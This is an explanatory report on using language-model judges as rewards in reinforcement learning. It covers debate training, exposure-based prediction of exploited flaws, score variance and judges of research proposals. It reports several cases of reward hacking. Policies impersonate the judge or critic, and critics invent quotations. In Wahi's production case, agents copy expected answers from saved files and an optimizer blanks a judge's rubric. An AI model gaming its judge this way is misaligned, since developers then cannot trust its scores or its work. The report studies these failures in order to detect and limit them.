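*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a way to reduce this exploitation without using a stronger judge for the reward. Policies with up to 8 billion parameters had learned to satisfy a rubric judge, but a stronger judge did not rate their responses as better. Leaving some of the criteria out of the reward at each step, and changing which ones were left out, raised the stronger judge's scores modestly, by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

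### Adding a critic

A developer with no stronger judge available can give the existing one some help. Commit-first judging rarely suits a judge weaker than the policy, which often can't solve the task. The Google DeepMind team led by Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead used the policy's own ability to find faults. Their method, debate training, works as follows:

1. The policy solves a competition maths problem. It reasons in private and shows only its written solution.
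2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short argument against it.
3. A weaker judge, which training never changes, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest. With six favorable votes out of eight, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

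After training, only the solver's first answer matters, and developers can discard the critic. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used it as the reward.

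Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy exploited the judge by declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language, and writing comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

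With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the answer key, so adding the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes declined steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then. That gain is also less certain than it looks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. They also did only a few runs: three with the plain judge, four with debate under varying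 settings, and one with the answer key.

The judge's ability still mattered. When the judge could not reason in private and had to reply in fewer than 50 words, policies exploited it faster, with or without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of this. With that extra turn, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

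Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up the exploitation, which is evidence against the common argument that comparing attempts is easier than scoring them. Asking the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. Using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

Debate moved some of the exploitation from the solver to the critic. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This restored the balance between solver and critic, but the limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

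The critic's behavior was still far from ideal under the limit. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It often pointed to steps that the solver had skipped, and sometimes quibbled over wording. Against the weakened judge it mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept dishonest critiques in principle, much as a court accepts a one-sided defense lawyer, as long as the solver's first answer improves. They call the critic's attempts to manipulate the judge one of the method's main drawbacks.

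*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and maths without any training, using newer pairs of models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5. Debate worked better than letting one model argue unopposed, but only when the judge was already capable enough. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is on its own. The judge's general ability did not predict which pairs would benefit.

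### From small models to frontier models

Current frontier models are far stronger than any policy trained in these experiments. Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' had at most 8 billion, and the debate experiment used models from 2025. The error rates won't carry over to a frontier judge, which would be unlikely to miss, for example, that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41.

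Developers, however, want judges for training frontier policies on long and difficult tasks rather than school arithmetic, and on those tasks the judge may be as unreliable as a small model is on word problems. If Wang's result holds at larger scales, a judge resists exploitation when its AUC is high on the answers it grades, and a frontier model's AUC can still be low on a frontier task. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on customer service were unreliable even before anyone had trained a policy against it.

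A larger policy doesn't seem to remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that the frontier models rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy. They didn't test the larger policies with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, so a larger policy might exploit weaknesses in that judge that the 7-billion-parameter one didn't.

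Short experiments probably understate the risk. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and stopping that early with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges would have missed the rapid rise in deceptive scores. Exploits may also generalize to new problems more easily than skills do. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the policy's ability to convince the judge on new problems suffered less than its ability to solve new problems when trained with answer-key rewards. They suggest that the same weakness in a judge can be exploited on many questions, whereas each question may require different mathematics.

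At the frontier, judges may also be weaker relative to the policy than in most of these studies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use existing models as judges for the next generation, which would often leave the judge weaker than the policy by the end of training. They hypothesise that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. The experiments with weak judges fit that prediction. The experiment with the strong rubric judge is evidence against it, because exploitation of the judge did not grow during training, although the policy still learned to exploit the rubric.

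## Whether a judge's test accuracy predicts its value as a reward

The surest way to compare judges is to train a policy against each one and check the results. That is expensive, so developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with human labels on a fixed set of answers. *ParaAgent* concluded from 100 labelled trajectories that its judge provided a reliable reward. *R^3* (2026), which presents a method for training robots to reason in words, drew the same conclusion after its judge matched the majority of three people on 90 of 100 responses. But those 100 responses came from the model before training, while the judge had to score responses the model wrote during training.

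### What a fixed test leaves out

A checker with fixed rules can become less accurate as the policy it rewards improves. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-based programs that compare a maths answer with the answer key. These programs recognised about 92% of correct answers from models that reason at length, and a higher share from weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers often take forms that the rules don't cover.

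*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) repeated its test of the judge after training. People labelled 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The judge agreed with them on 95% of the later answers, and it never accepted an answer they had rejected at either stage. This is good evidence that the policy hadn't learned to fool this judge. The paper adapted the judge's prompt from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions whose standard grading prompt includes the correct answer, so a judge that isn't given the correct answer might not do as well.

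A fixed test also mixes answers to many questions. GRPO requires comparing answers to the same question, and Chen and colleagues' judge was worse at this.

Some mistakes also do less harm than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed which reward errors affect training. Suppose a policy's attempts score 0.6 on average, and the judge gives a poor answer 0.3 and a slightly better one 0.2. This wrong ranking lowers the judge's test accuracy, but training reinforces neither answer because both score below average. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are also harmless, at least until training makes those answers more common.

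### Similar test scores, different policies

Two judges can do equally well on a test and train very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model built for judging, performed about equally on three standard benchmarks. It then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

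Huang and colleagues found that improving a judge's test results could make it a worse reward. They had a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, with the answer key in its prompt. This raised the policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned the small model to check answers better. On the fixed test, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker and scored only 55.6% at best.

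Shang and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many more runs. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing, and compared each reward model's ranking accuracy with how much the policy improved. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Ignoring the harmless errors usually strengthened it, but accuracy was still a weak predictor. The improvement was measured with another reward model, which is only a stand-in for ground truth.

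A fixed test can be more useful if it resembles the work the judge will do. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores tracked the quality of the resulting policies much more closely than other benchmarks' scores did.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker accepted some short responses that contained no mathematics, such as a bare claim to be correct. Many judges have similar flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

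They reasoned that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × judge's FPR on the pattern

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made 256 attempts at maths problems per step. The 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues were tracking appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy. Before GRPO, they therefore trained the policy to produce these patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, about three quarters of which were its own correct answers and the rest flawed responses containing the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once.

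The 36 main runs used seven judges, all of which saw the correct answer. Four judges each supplied the reward in three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three, used to test whether the prediction carried over, each supplied it in three runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls with no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure before training began.

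The policy exploited a judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false positive rate (FPR) on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy wrote it. That pattern had the highest FPR in six runs and was the one written most often in two, with one run in both groups. In the other five runs it was neither, so only the product of the two rates identified it.

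Six more runs tested the formula with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge.

| Run | Pattern | Share of policy's attempts | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
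| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, pattern A's exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepted pattern B more often, but the policy wrote it too rarely to match that exposure. In the second run, the policy exploited pattern B first, although it wrote pattern C more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when the exploitation would start.

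Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with the first four judges. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for FPR alone and 0.379 for the judge's accuracy on a fixed test. An AUC below 0.5 means the more accurate judges tended to be the ones the policy exploited.

The figure of 0.379 rests on only four judges, with accuracies from 93% to 98.5%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the least accurate judge in one of three runs, the two in between in all three, and the most accurate in none. Each judge also has only one accuracy score, so accuracy can't rank the patterns within a run. A fairer reading is that accuracy carried little information here.

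Wang's experiment with school arithmetic seems to show the opposite, because judges with a higher AUC before training held up better. The results probably differ because the policies exploited different kinds of errors. Wang's policies got the judge to accept ordinary wrong solutions, and the initial test included many of these. Lyu and colleagues also tested accuracy on the policy's own answers, but they used answers generated before they planted the patterns, so the test could hardly have included the responses that training later favored.

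Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs the policy later adopted a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Blocking a known flaw didn't help for long. When the researchers reran two of the exploited runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, the policy moved to a different one within 10 to 20 steps of when the original exploit had started.

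The result is limited evidence about ordinary training because the patterns were planted. The three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, and the policy was small. A developer can also compute exposure only for patterns somebody has thought to look for. Responses that only claim to be correct are easy to count, but convincing solutions with one wrong step are harder to count because they have no fixed wording.

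### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the policy never exploited a judge, even when a pattern's exposure reached 9.4. The judges weren't stricter on easy problems. Early in training, the first four judges accepted 14.7% of the flawed responses on both easy and hard problems.

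Part of the explanation is how GRPO scales rewards. Let q be the share of attempts that the judge accepts. In a group of eight, an accepted attempt scores 1, which is 1 − q above the average. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives

advantage = √(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

The 7 and 8 appear because this version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation, which makes advantages slightly smaller than in the earlier examples. On hard problems the judges accepted about 21% of attempts, and on easy ones about 64%:

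- hard: √(7 × 0.79 ÷ (8 × 0.21)) ≈ 1.81
- easy: √(7 × 0.36 ÷ (8 × 0.64)) ≈ 0.70

An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore has about 2.6 times as much influence on the policy. But so does an accepted correct answer, so this can't fully explain why the policy preferred to cheat. It also matters how often the judge accepts the exploit compared with everything else the policy writes. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is roughly

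(FPR − q) ÷ √(q × (1 − q))

For pattern A, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, the average advantage is (0.61 − 0.21) ÷ 0.41, or about +0.98, on hard problems and (0.61 − 0.64) ÷ 0.48, or about −0.06, on easy ones. Training therefore rewards the same flaw strongly when honest attempts usually fail and penalizes it slightly when they usually succeed. Multiplying the average advantage by how often the policy writes the pattern gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.993.

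The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, the result is consistent with Zhou's argument that the risk is greatest where the policy usually fails, and it adds a reason why training would move in that direction.

### Judges that score everything alike

A judge can also fail by giving nearly every attempt the same score, and an accuracy test may not reveal this. Even a judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A judge that gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has perfect accuracy. The researchers proved that when rewards vary little across the answers a policy is likely to write, training is slow however accurate the rewards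 are. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes that minimum ten times as long. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can give nearly the same reward to all of another policy's outputs.

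GRPO partly compensates when a judge's scores are close together, because dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the differences. But this enlarges random variation just as much, and it can't separate equal scores.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, ran into this problem with a judge that they used alongside program tests. They trained a planner, a model that writes a plan for solving a problem. A second model, the executor, wrote a program from the plan, and tests checked whether it worked. The reward was

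reward = ½ × test result + ½ × s × u

Here s is the judge's score for the plan, from 0 to 1, and u is how much the plan raises the executor's chance of success compared with having no plan. The researchers proved what happens when s is constant:

1. Let q be the executor's chance of success with a particular plan, and q₀ its chance without one. Then u = q − q₀, and the average reward is ½q + ½s(q − q₀).
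2. If the judge gives every plan in the group the same score c, the average reward becomes ½(1 + c)q − ½cq₀.
3. The last term is the same for every plan, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average.
4. The factor ½(1 + c) stretches every remaining difference equally, so it disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.
5. Only q is left, which is what the tests alone would have rewarded.

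For example, suppose three plans have success chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of success without a plan is 0.2, and the judge gives every plan a score of 1. The average rewards are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were the success chances themselves, so the judge's score has no effect. If that score were the whole reward, every advantage would be zero and the planner would learn nothing.

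The real judge, Qwen2.5-7B with a detailed rubric, came close to this, giving the top score to 573 of 600 plans. With this judge in the reward, the system solved 51.5% of programming problems, compared with 52.3% when the tests were the only reward. Replacing the judge with a reward model trained to tell sound plans from subtly damaged ones raised the figure to 54.9%. The judge and the reward model used the same rubric, so the improvement probably came from the training.

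### Rating scales and the order of critique and verdict

A developer can also change how the judge reports its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained two small policies on medical and science questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Each judge checked responses against a rubric, and the trained policies were compared on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the final grading. The results therefore show which policies GPT-OSS-120B graded higher, and it may share weaknesses with GPT-OSS-20B, which is from the same family.

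In the first experiment, the judge scored each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0–10 ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, only slightly more than chance would give, but they did better in seven of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. The gains were at most about three points out of 100.

Ratings produced these better policies even though GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with them than with true or false in all four settings, measured against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. The researchers suggest that ratings helped by breaking ties. With true or false, 26% to 38% of the pairs of responses in a group received identical rewards. If two responses both meet a criterion, but one does so fully and the other barely, ratings of 9 and 6 let GRPO reinforce the first more strongly.

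Ties can't be the full explanation, though. In one setting, telling GPT-OSS-20B to give only a verdict, with no critique, raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%. Every response then had the same reward in 39% of groups, but the resulting policy scored as well as before.

Finer scores can also make training worse. Shang and colleagues trained a policy to follow two instructions in the same response, one of which might be to start with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the policy to follow only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it to follow both. A rating scale also gives partial credit, so it may have the same effect on tasks where partial success is common and full success is rare.

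Asking the judge for its verdict before its critique gave the best policy, or tied for the best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the smaller judge but only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. A weak judge that writes its critique first may base its verdict on a mistake in the critique. Verdict-first output was also more accurate than the alternatives in five of eight settings, mainly because the judge recognised more of the criteria that responses had met. However, it wrongly passed more of the criteria that responses had not met.

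This doesn't contradict the evidence that reasoning can help a judge. Liu and colleagues trained their judges to reason before scoring, whereas the 3-billion-parameter judge here had no such training and wrote only a short explanation.

Asking the judge to score all the criteria in one reply takes less compute than scoring them separately, but it produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the share of groups in which every response had the same reward rose from 3% to 34%, and the policy's score on science questions fell by about two points.

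## What this means where no outcome can be checked

Developers can measure a judge's errors only on attempts whose results they know. But they mostly want judges for tasks where they don't know the results, so they have to assume that the error rates they measure on one kind of task will hold on another.

The judge's verdicts can't show whether that assumption is right. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of accepted attempts gives

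accuracy = (share accepted − FPR) ÷ J

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a policy's research summaries. If it accepts 90% of correct summaries and 20% of incorrect ones, the same rates as on the tasks where the developer tested it, then 57% of the summaries are correct. If it still accepts 90% of correct summaries but accepts 50% of incorrect ones, only 25% are correct. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the acceptance rate, which is 60% in both.

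### When a measured error rate carries over

A judge's FPR is an average over different kinds of wrong answer:

FPR = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Here w is the share of wrong answers that are of a given kind, and f is how often the judge accepts answers of that kind. A measured FPR will hold on the new tasks if the policy makes the same mix of mistakes and the judge accepts each kind as often as before. Changes in w and f could also cancel out, but a developer can't rely on that.

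In an invented example, 80% of a policy's wrong programs are obviously broken, and the judge accepts 5% of those. The other 20% are convincing, and the judge accepts 60% of them, for an FPR of 0.16. Of the policy's wrong research summaries, 30% are obviously bad and 70% are convincing, so the FPR rises to about 0.44 even if the judge accepts each kind at the same rate as before. If its acceptance rate for convincing errors also rises to 90%, because no test or file exposes them, the FPR reaches about 0.65. With a TPR of 0.9 throughout, J falls from 0.74 for the programs to about 0.25 in this last case.

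Judges probably tend to make more errors on tasks where no outcome can be checked. When an outcome can be checked, it is because mistakes leave traces, such as a failed test or a wrong database entry, and a judge can often see the same traces. Training can also change the mix of mistakes an agent makes on a task, so even an error rate measured on the right kind of task goes out of date.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested whether critics for coding agents carry over from benchmark tasks to work for real users. A critic is a judge that reads an agent's trajectory and predicts whether it succeeded. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where unit tests supplied the outcome, had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on the real work. That is no better than guessing, even though both settings involved writing code. The outcomes of the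 real work were noisy, but random noise alone would only pull a useful critic's AUC toward 0.5, not below it.

### Judging research proposals

Carry-over is even harder to test for research proposals, because it can take years to find out whether an idea was good. Anthropic treats human judgment as the only available ground truth for such tasks. Since people often disagree, its researchers looked for cases where people agreed.

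*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about.

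At its highest reasoning effort, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. At low effort it scored 48%. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, roughly 40% to 60% for 92 pairs.

The human standard is less solid than it appears from the 77% figure. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for strongly confident scores, and the two-point minimum raised it further. Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal.

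In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their scores with each other and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion.

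The models' errors weren't random, which weakens one possible defense of the second position, that 60% is still better than chance and training averages over many comparisons. By the earlier standard of twice the standard error, about 96 pairs are enough to tell a 60% judge from a coin toss, but averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices, despite instructions not to focus on it. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though over only 18 pairs.

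This bias matters for training because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but it did worse on pairs that answered the same question, which are the comparisons a GRPO reward would depend on. A policy trained on Fable 5's verdicts would probably learn to answer the question neatly, whether or not the research was worth doing. Even a judge that matched every label in *TASTE* would only reproduce these researchers' preferences, which may differ from what would have produced better research.

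Models do much better at research when experiments supply the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave each model a fixed research problem and had it design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human experts. Its estimated compute multiplier was 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much compute for experiments to reach the same score, although the uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

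The two benchmarks test different skills, because a model that designs experiments can learn from each result before planning the next. A high score on *TasteVal* is therefore weak evidence that a model can pick the better of two untested proposals.

### Checking many rules at once

A judge can also change its verdict on the same answer because of what else it has to check. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company's models should behave.

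In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant called it generally safe, suggested trying it for a few weeks and didn't mention seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it checked all 57 rules together. In another case, a reply told someone who was "buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B flagged that this could encourage illegal behavior when it checked one rule, but labeled the advice safe when it checked all 57.

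Liao and colleagues found that judges nearly always became more lenient when they checked a rule as part of a larger set. For every model they tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. A developer who tests a judge one rule at a time and then uses it with the whole set would therefore tend to underestimate how many violations it misses. Training the judge and writing clearer rules reliably helped, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not.

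Contradictions like these reveal errors without ground truth, because a response can't break a rule and also break none. If the two methods contradict each other on 20% of responses, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one method is wrong on 10% or more. The comparison doesn't show which method is wrong. The stricter verdict may be wrong, since reading a rule alongside others can legitimately change what it means. Agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct either. Im's customer-service judge almost always repeated its verdict but still accepted most failures.

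Checking every rule separately has its own problem, because small error rates compound. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of its single-rule checks, and these errors are independent. A response that follows all 57 rules would then have a 0.98⁵⁷, or about 32%, chance of passing every check. The policy might learn to write bland answers that give the judge little to flag.

### Having experts check a hidden sample

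The most direct way to check whether a judge still works is to have experts label a random sample of the policy's latest outputs. The experts shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and neither the judge nor the training program should have access to the experts' labels. The labeled sample then serves the same purpose as Zhou's hidden answer key. Because it comes from the actual task and the current policy, the developer doesn't have to assume that error rates carry over from another task or an earlier policy.

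Expert labels take a lot of time to collect, though. In *TASTE*, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them. With 45 questions and four researchers per question, that comes to 90 hours of work for 92 usable pairs, or about an hour per pair. Repeating this every few hundred training steps would soon take more expert time than many projects have.

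A small sample can be enough to estimate how often a judge makes common mistakes, but it can easily miss a rare exploit. If 1% of the policy's outputs contain a new trick, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Early detection matters because training can quickly make a rare trick common once the judge rewards it.

Errors in the experts' labels also distort the measurement. Suppose half of the attempts are right and the experts mislabel a fifth of all attempts at random. A perfect judge would then appear to accept 80% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.6 instead of 1. But if the experts and the judge accept the same convincing mistakes, the judge looks better than it is. The experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest this could happen, because people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

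More time and better evidence should make experts harder to fool, since they can follow up citations, rerun an analysis or discuss a case with a colleague. But on some questions they will still disagree after doing all of this. *TASTE* excludes most such cases by design, but a policy that writes research proposals will produce them constantly, and the hidden sample can't show whether the judge rewarded the right proposal.

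### Waiting for real outcomes

Some tasks have an outcome that arrives late. A coding agent may finish its work days before anyone decides whether to use that work. Wang and colleagues built their critic from 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents, which they divided into about 152,000 segments. Each segment began with a user's request and ended when the agent reported that it had finished.

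They used two later events as evidence of success. One was whether the project merged the pull request, the package of proposed changes that included the agent's code. This is a crude measure, because every segment that contributed to a merged request counts as a success, even if someone later replaced all of its code. The other was code survival:

survival = lines from the segment in the final merged version ÷ lines the segment added or changed

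Code survival is the fraction of an agent's lines that remain in the merged version, so if an agent wrote 200 lines and 150 were kept, survival is 0.75. Critics trained on code survival were consistently better at telling good work from bad than critics trained on merge results, even though only 4% of segments had a survival score, compared with 6% that had a merge result.

To learn from the remaining segments, the researchers had a language model look for 24 signs of how the work had gone, such as skipped tests or a frustrated reply from the user. The critic learned to predict both these signs and the outcome. On benchmarks, the success rate was 15 to 21 percentage points lower when the agent showed one of the main behavioral failures, such as insufficient testing. On real work, the differences were smaller and less consistent, though the success rate was 13 points lower when a user asked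 to remove or revert changes.

The finished critic picked one of eight attempts at problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark scored with unit tests. On the problems where picking could help, its success rate was 15.9 points higher than that of a random pick. The researchers also used the critic to stop searching early and to select examples for fine-tuning, and they suggest using it as a reward for reinforcement learning.

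Surviving code can still be wrong, since a subtle bug may go unnoticed until after the merge, and a user may rewrite correct code to suit the project's style. The labelled segments also aren't a random sample, because work that never led to a commit has no survival score. GRPO needs a score for each attempt right away, so a developer would use delayed outcomes mainly to train a critic that predicts them. That critic is another imperfect judge, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

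Researchers have also used later outcomes to judge research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals using only the literature available in 2025, then measured how closely these matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the papers they cited and in the ideas they proposed. The earlier *TastyBench* had models predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, though the paper suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure.

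Both measures depend on what other researchers choose to do. An excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly in *IdeaTaste*, and a fashionable mistake could score well. A policy rewarded this way might learn to follow trends without getting better at research.

### Letting fixed checks overrule the judge

A program can often check part of a task even when it can't assess the whole. For example, it can confirm that the sources cited in a report exist. A developer can set the reward to zero whenever such a check fails, regardless of the judge's score.

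Adding a check in this way can't raise the FPR, because an attempt still earns a reward only if the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40. A check that blocks half of the wrong attempts the judge accepts, and 5% of the right ones, lowers the TPR to 0.855 and the FPR to 0.20, so J rises from 0.50 to about 0.66. But training will tend to favor the wrong attempts that still earn a reward, which are the ones the check doesn't cover.

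*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one practitioner's use of fixed checks in production over several months of prompt optimization. A language model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to get a higher score, and no model's weights were trained. Most of the work was contract and compliance review, and one set of tasks rated the quality of code. The table lists three cases in which the score was misleading.

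| What happened | Measured result | What the score concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents opened saved result files and copied the expected answers | 100% of 47 contract cases passed | The pass rate was 68.1% in a clean sandbox |
| The optimizer filled explanations with the judge's preferred terms | Pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent was no better at finding defects |
| The optimizer replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder | The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points | The judge's replies had no scores, so the software entered 3 for everything |

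The agents got the perfect score in the first row because they had access to the answers, not because the judge was at fault. The remedy was a sandbox with no old files or tools. Wahi noticed the problem because one test case mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. No honest analysis would do that, yet the agents had passed the case. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

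In the code-quality work, too, the judge's error rate did not carry over. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its scores from 1 to 5 exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On all 54 directories, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the 54 include the 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the other 39. Engineers supplied the reference scores for the 15, and a language model that Wahi had calibrated on those 15 supplied the scores for the other 39. The drop therefore reflects both overfitting and the change in the source of the reference scores.

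Four rounds of rewriting that judge's rubric brought no improvement. Having the judge explain itself before scoring raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The small rubric judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* worked best when it scored first, so developers probably need to test the order for each judge.

In Wahi's current system, each proposed change to a prompt has to pass three stages:

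1. A program checks it for forbidden content, such as instructions to read files, and for too many edits.
2. A language model reviews it. If the program has rejected the change, the reviewer can't overrule the rejection.
3. The system applies the change and reruns the test cases, then undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

Over about 50 rounds, automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the program's checks and the language model's review but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a change was evidently a poor way to predict its effect. Two rejections were not useful, because the program enforced a stricter limit on examples than the one in the optimizer's instructions.

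The last stage still depends partly on a judge. For free-form contract work, a language model decides whether each output satisfies a written requirement, so a change that makes this model wrongly accept outputs can raise the pass rate. Wahi also didn't run the system without the checks for comparison. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and all the models came from one family.

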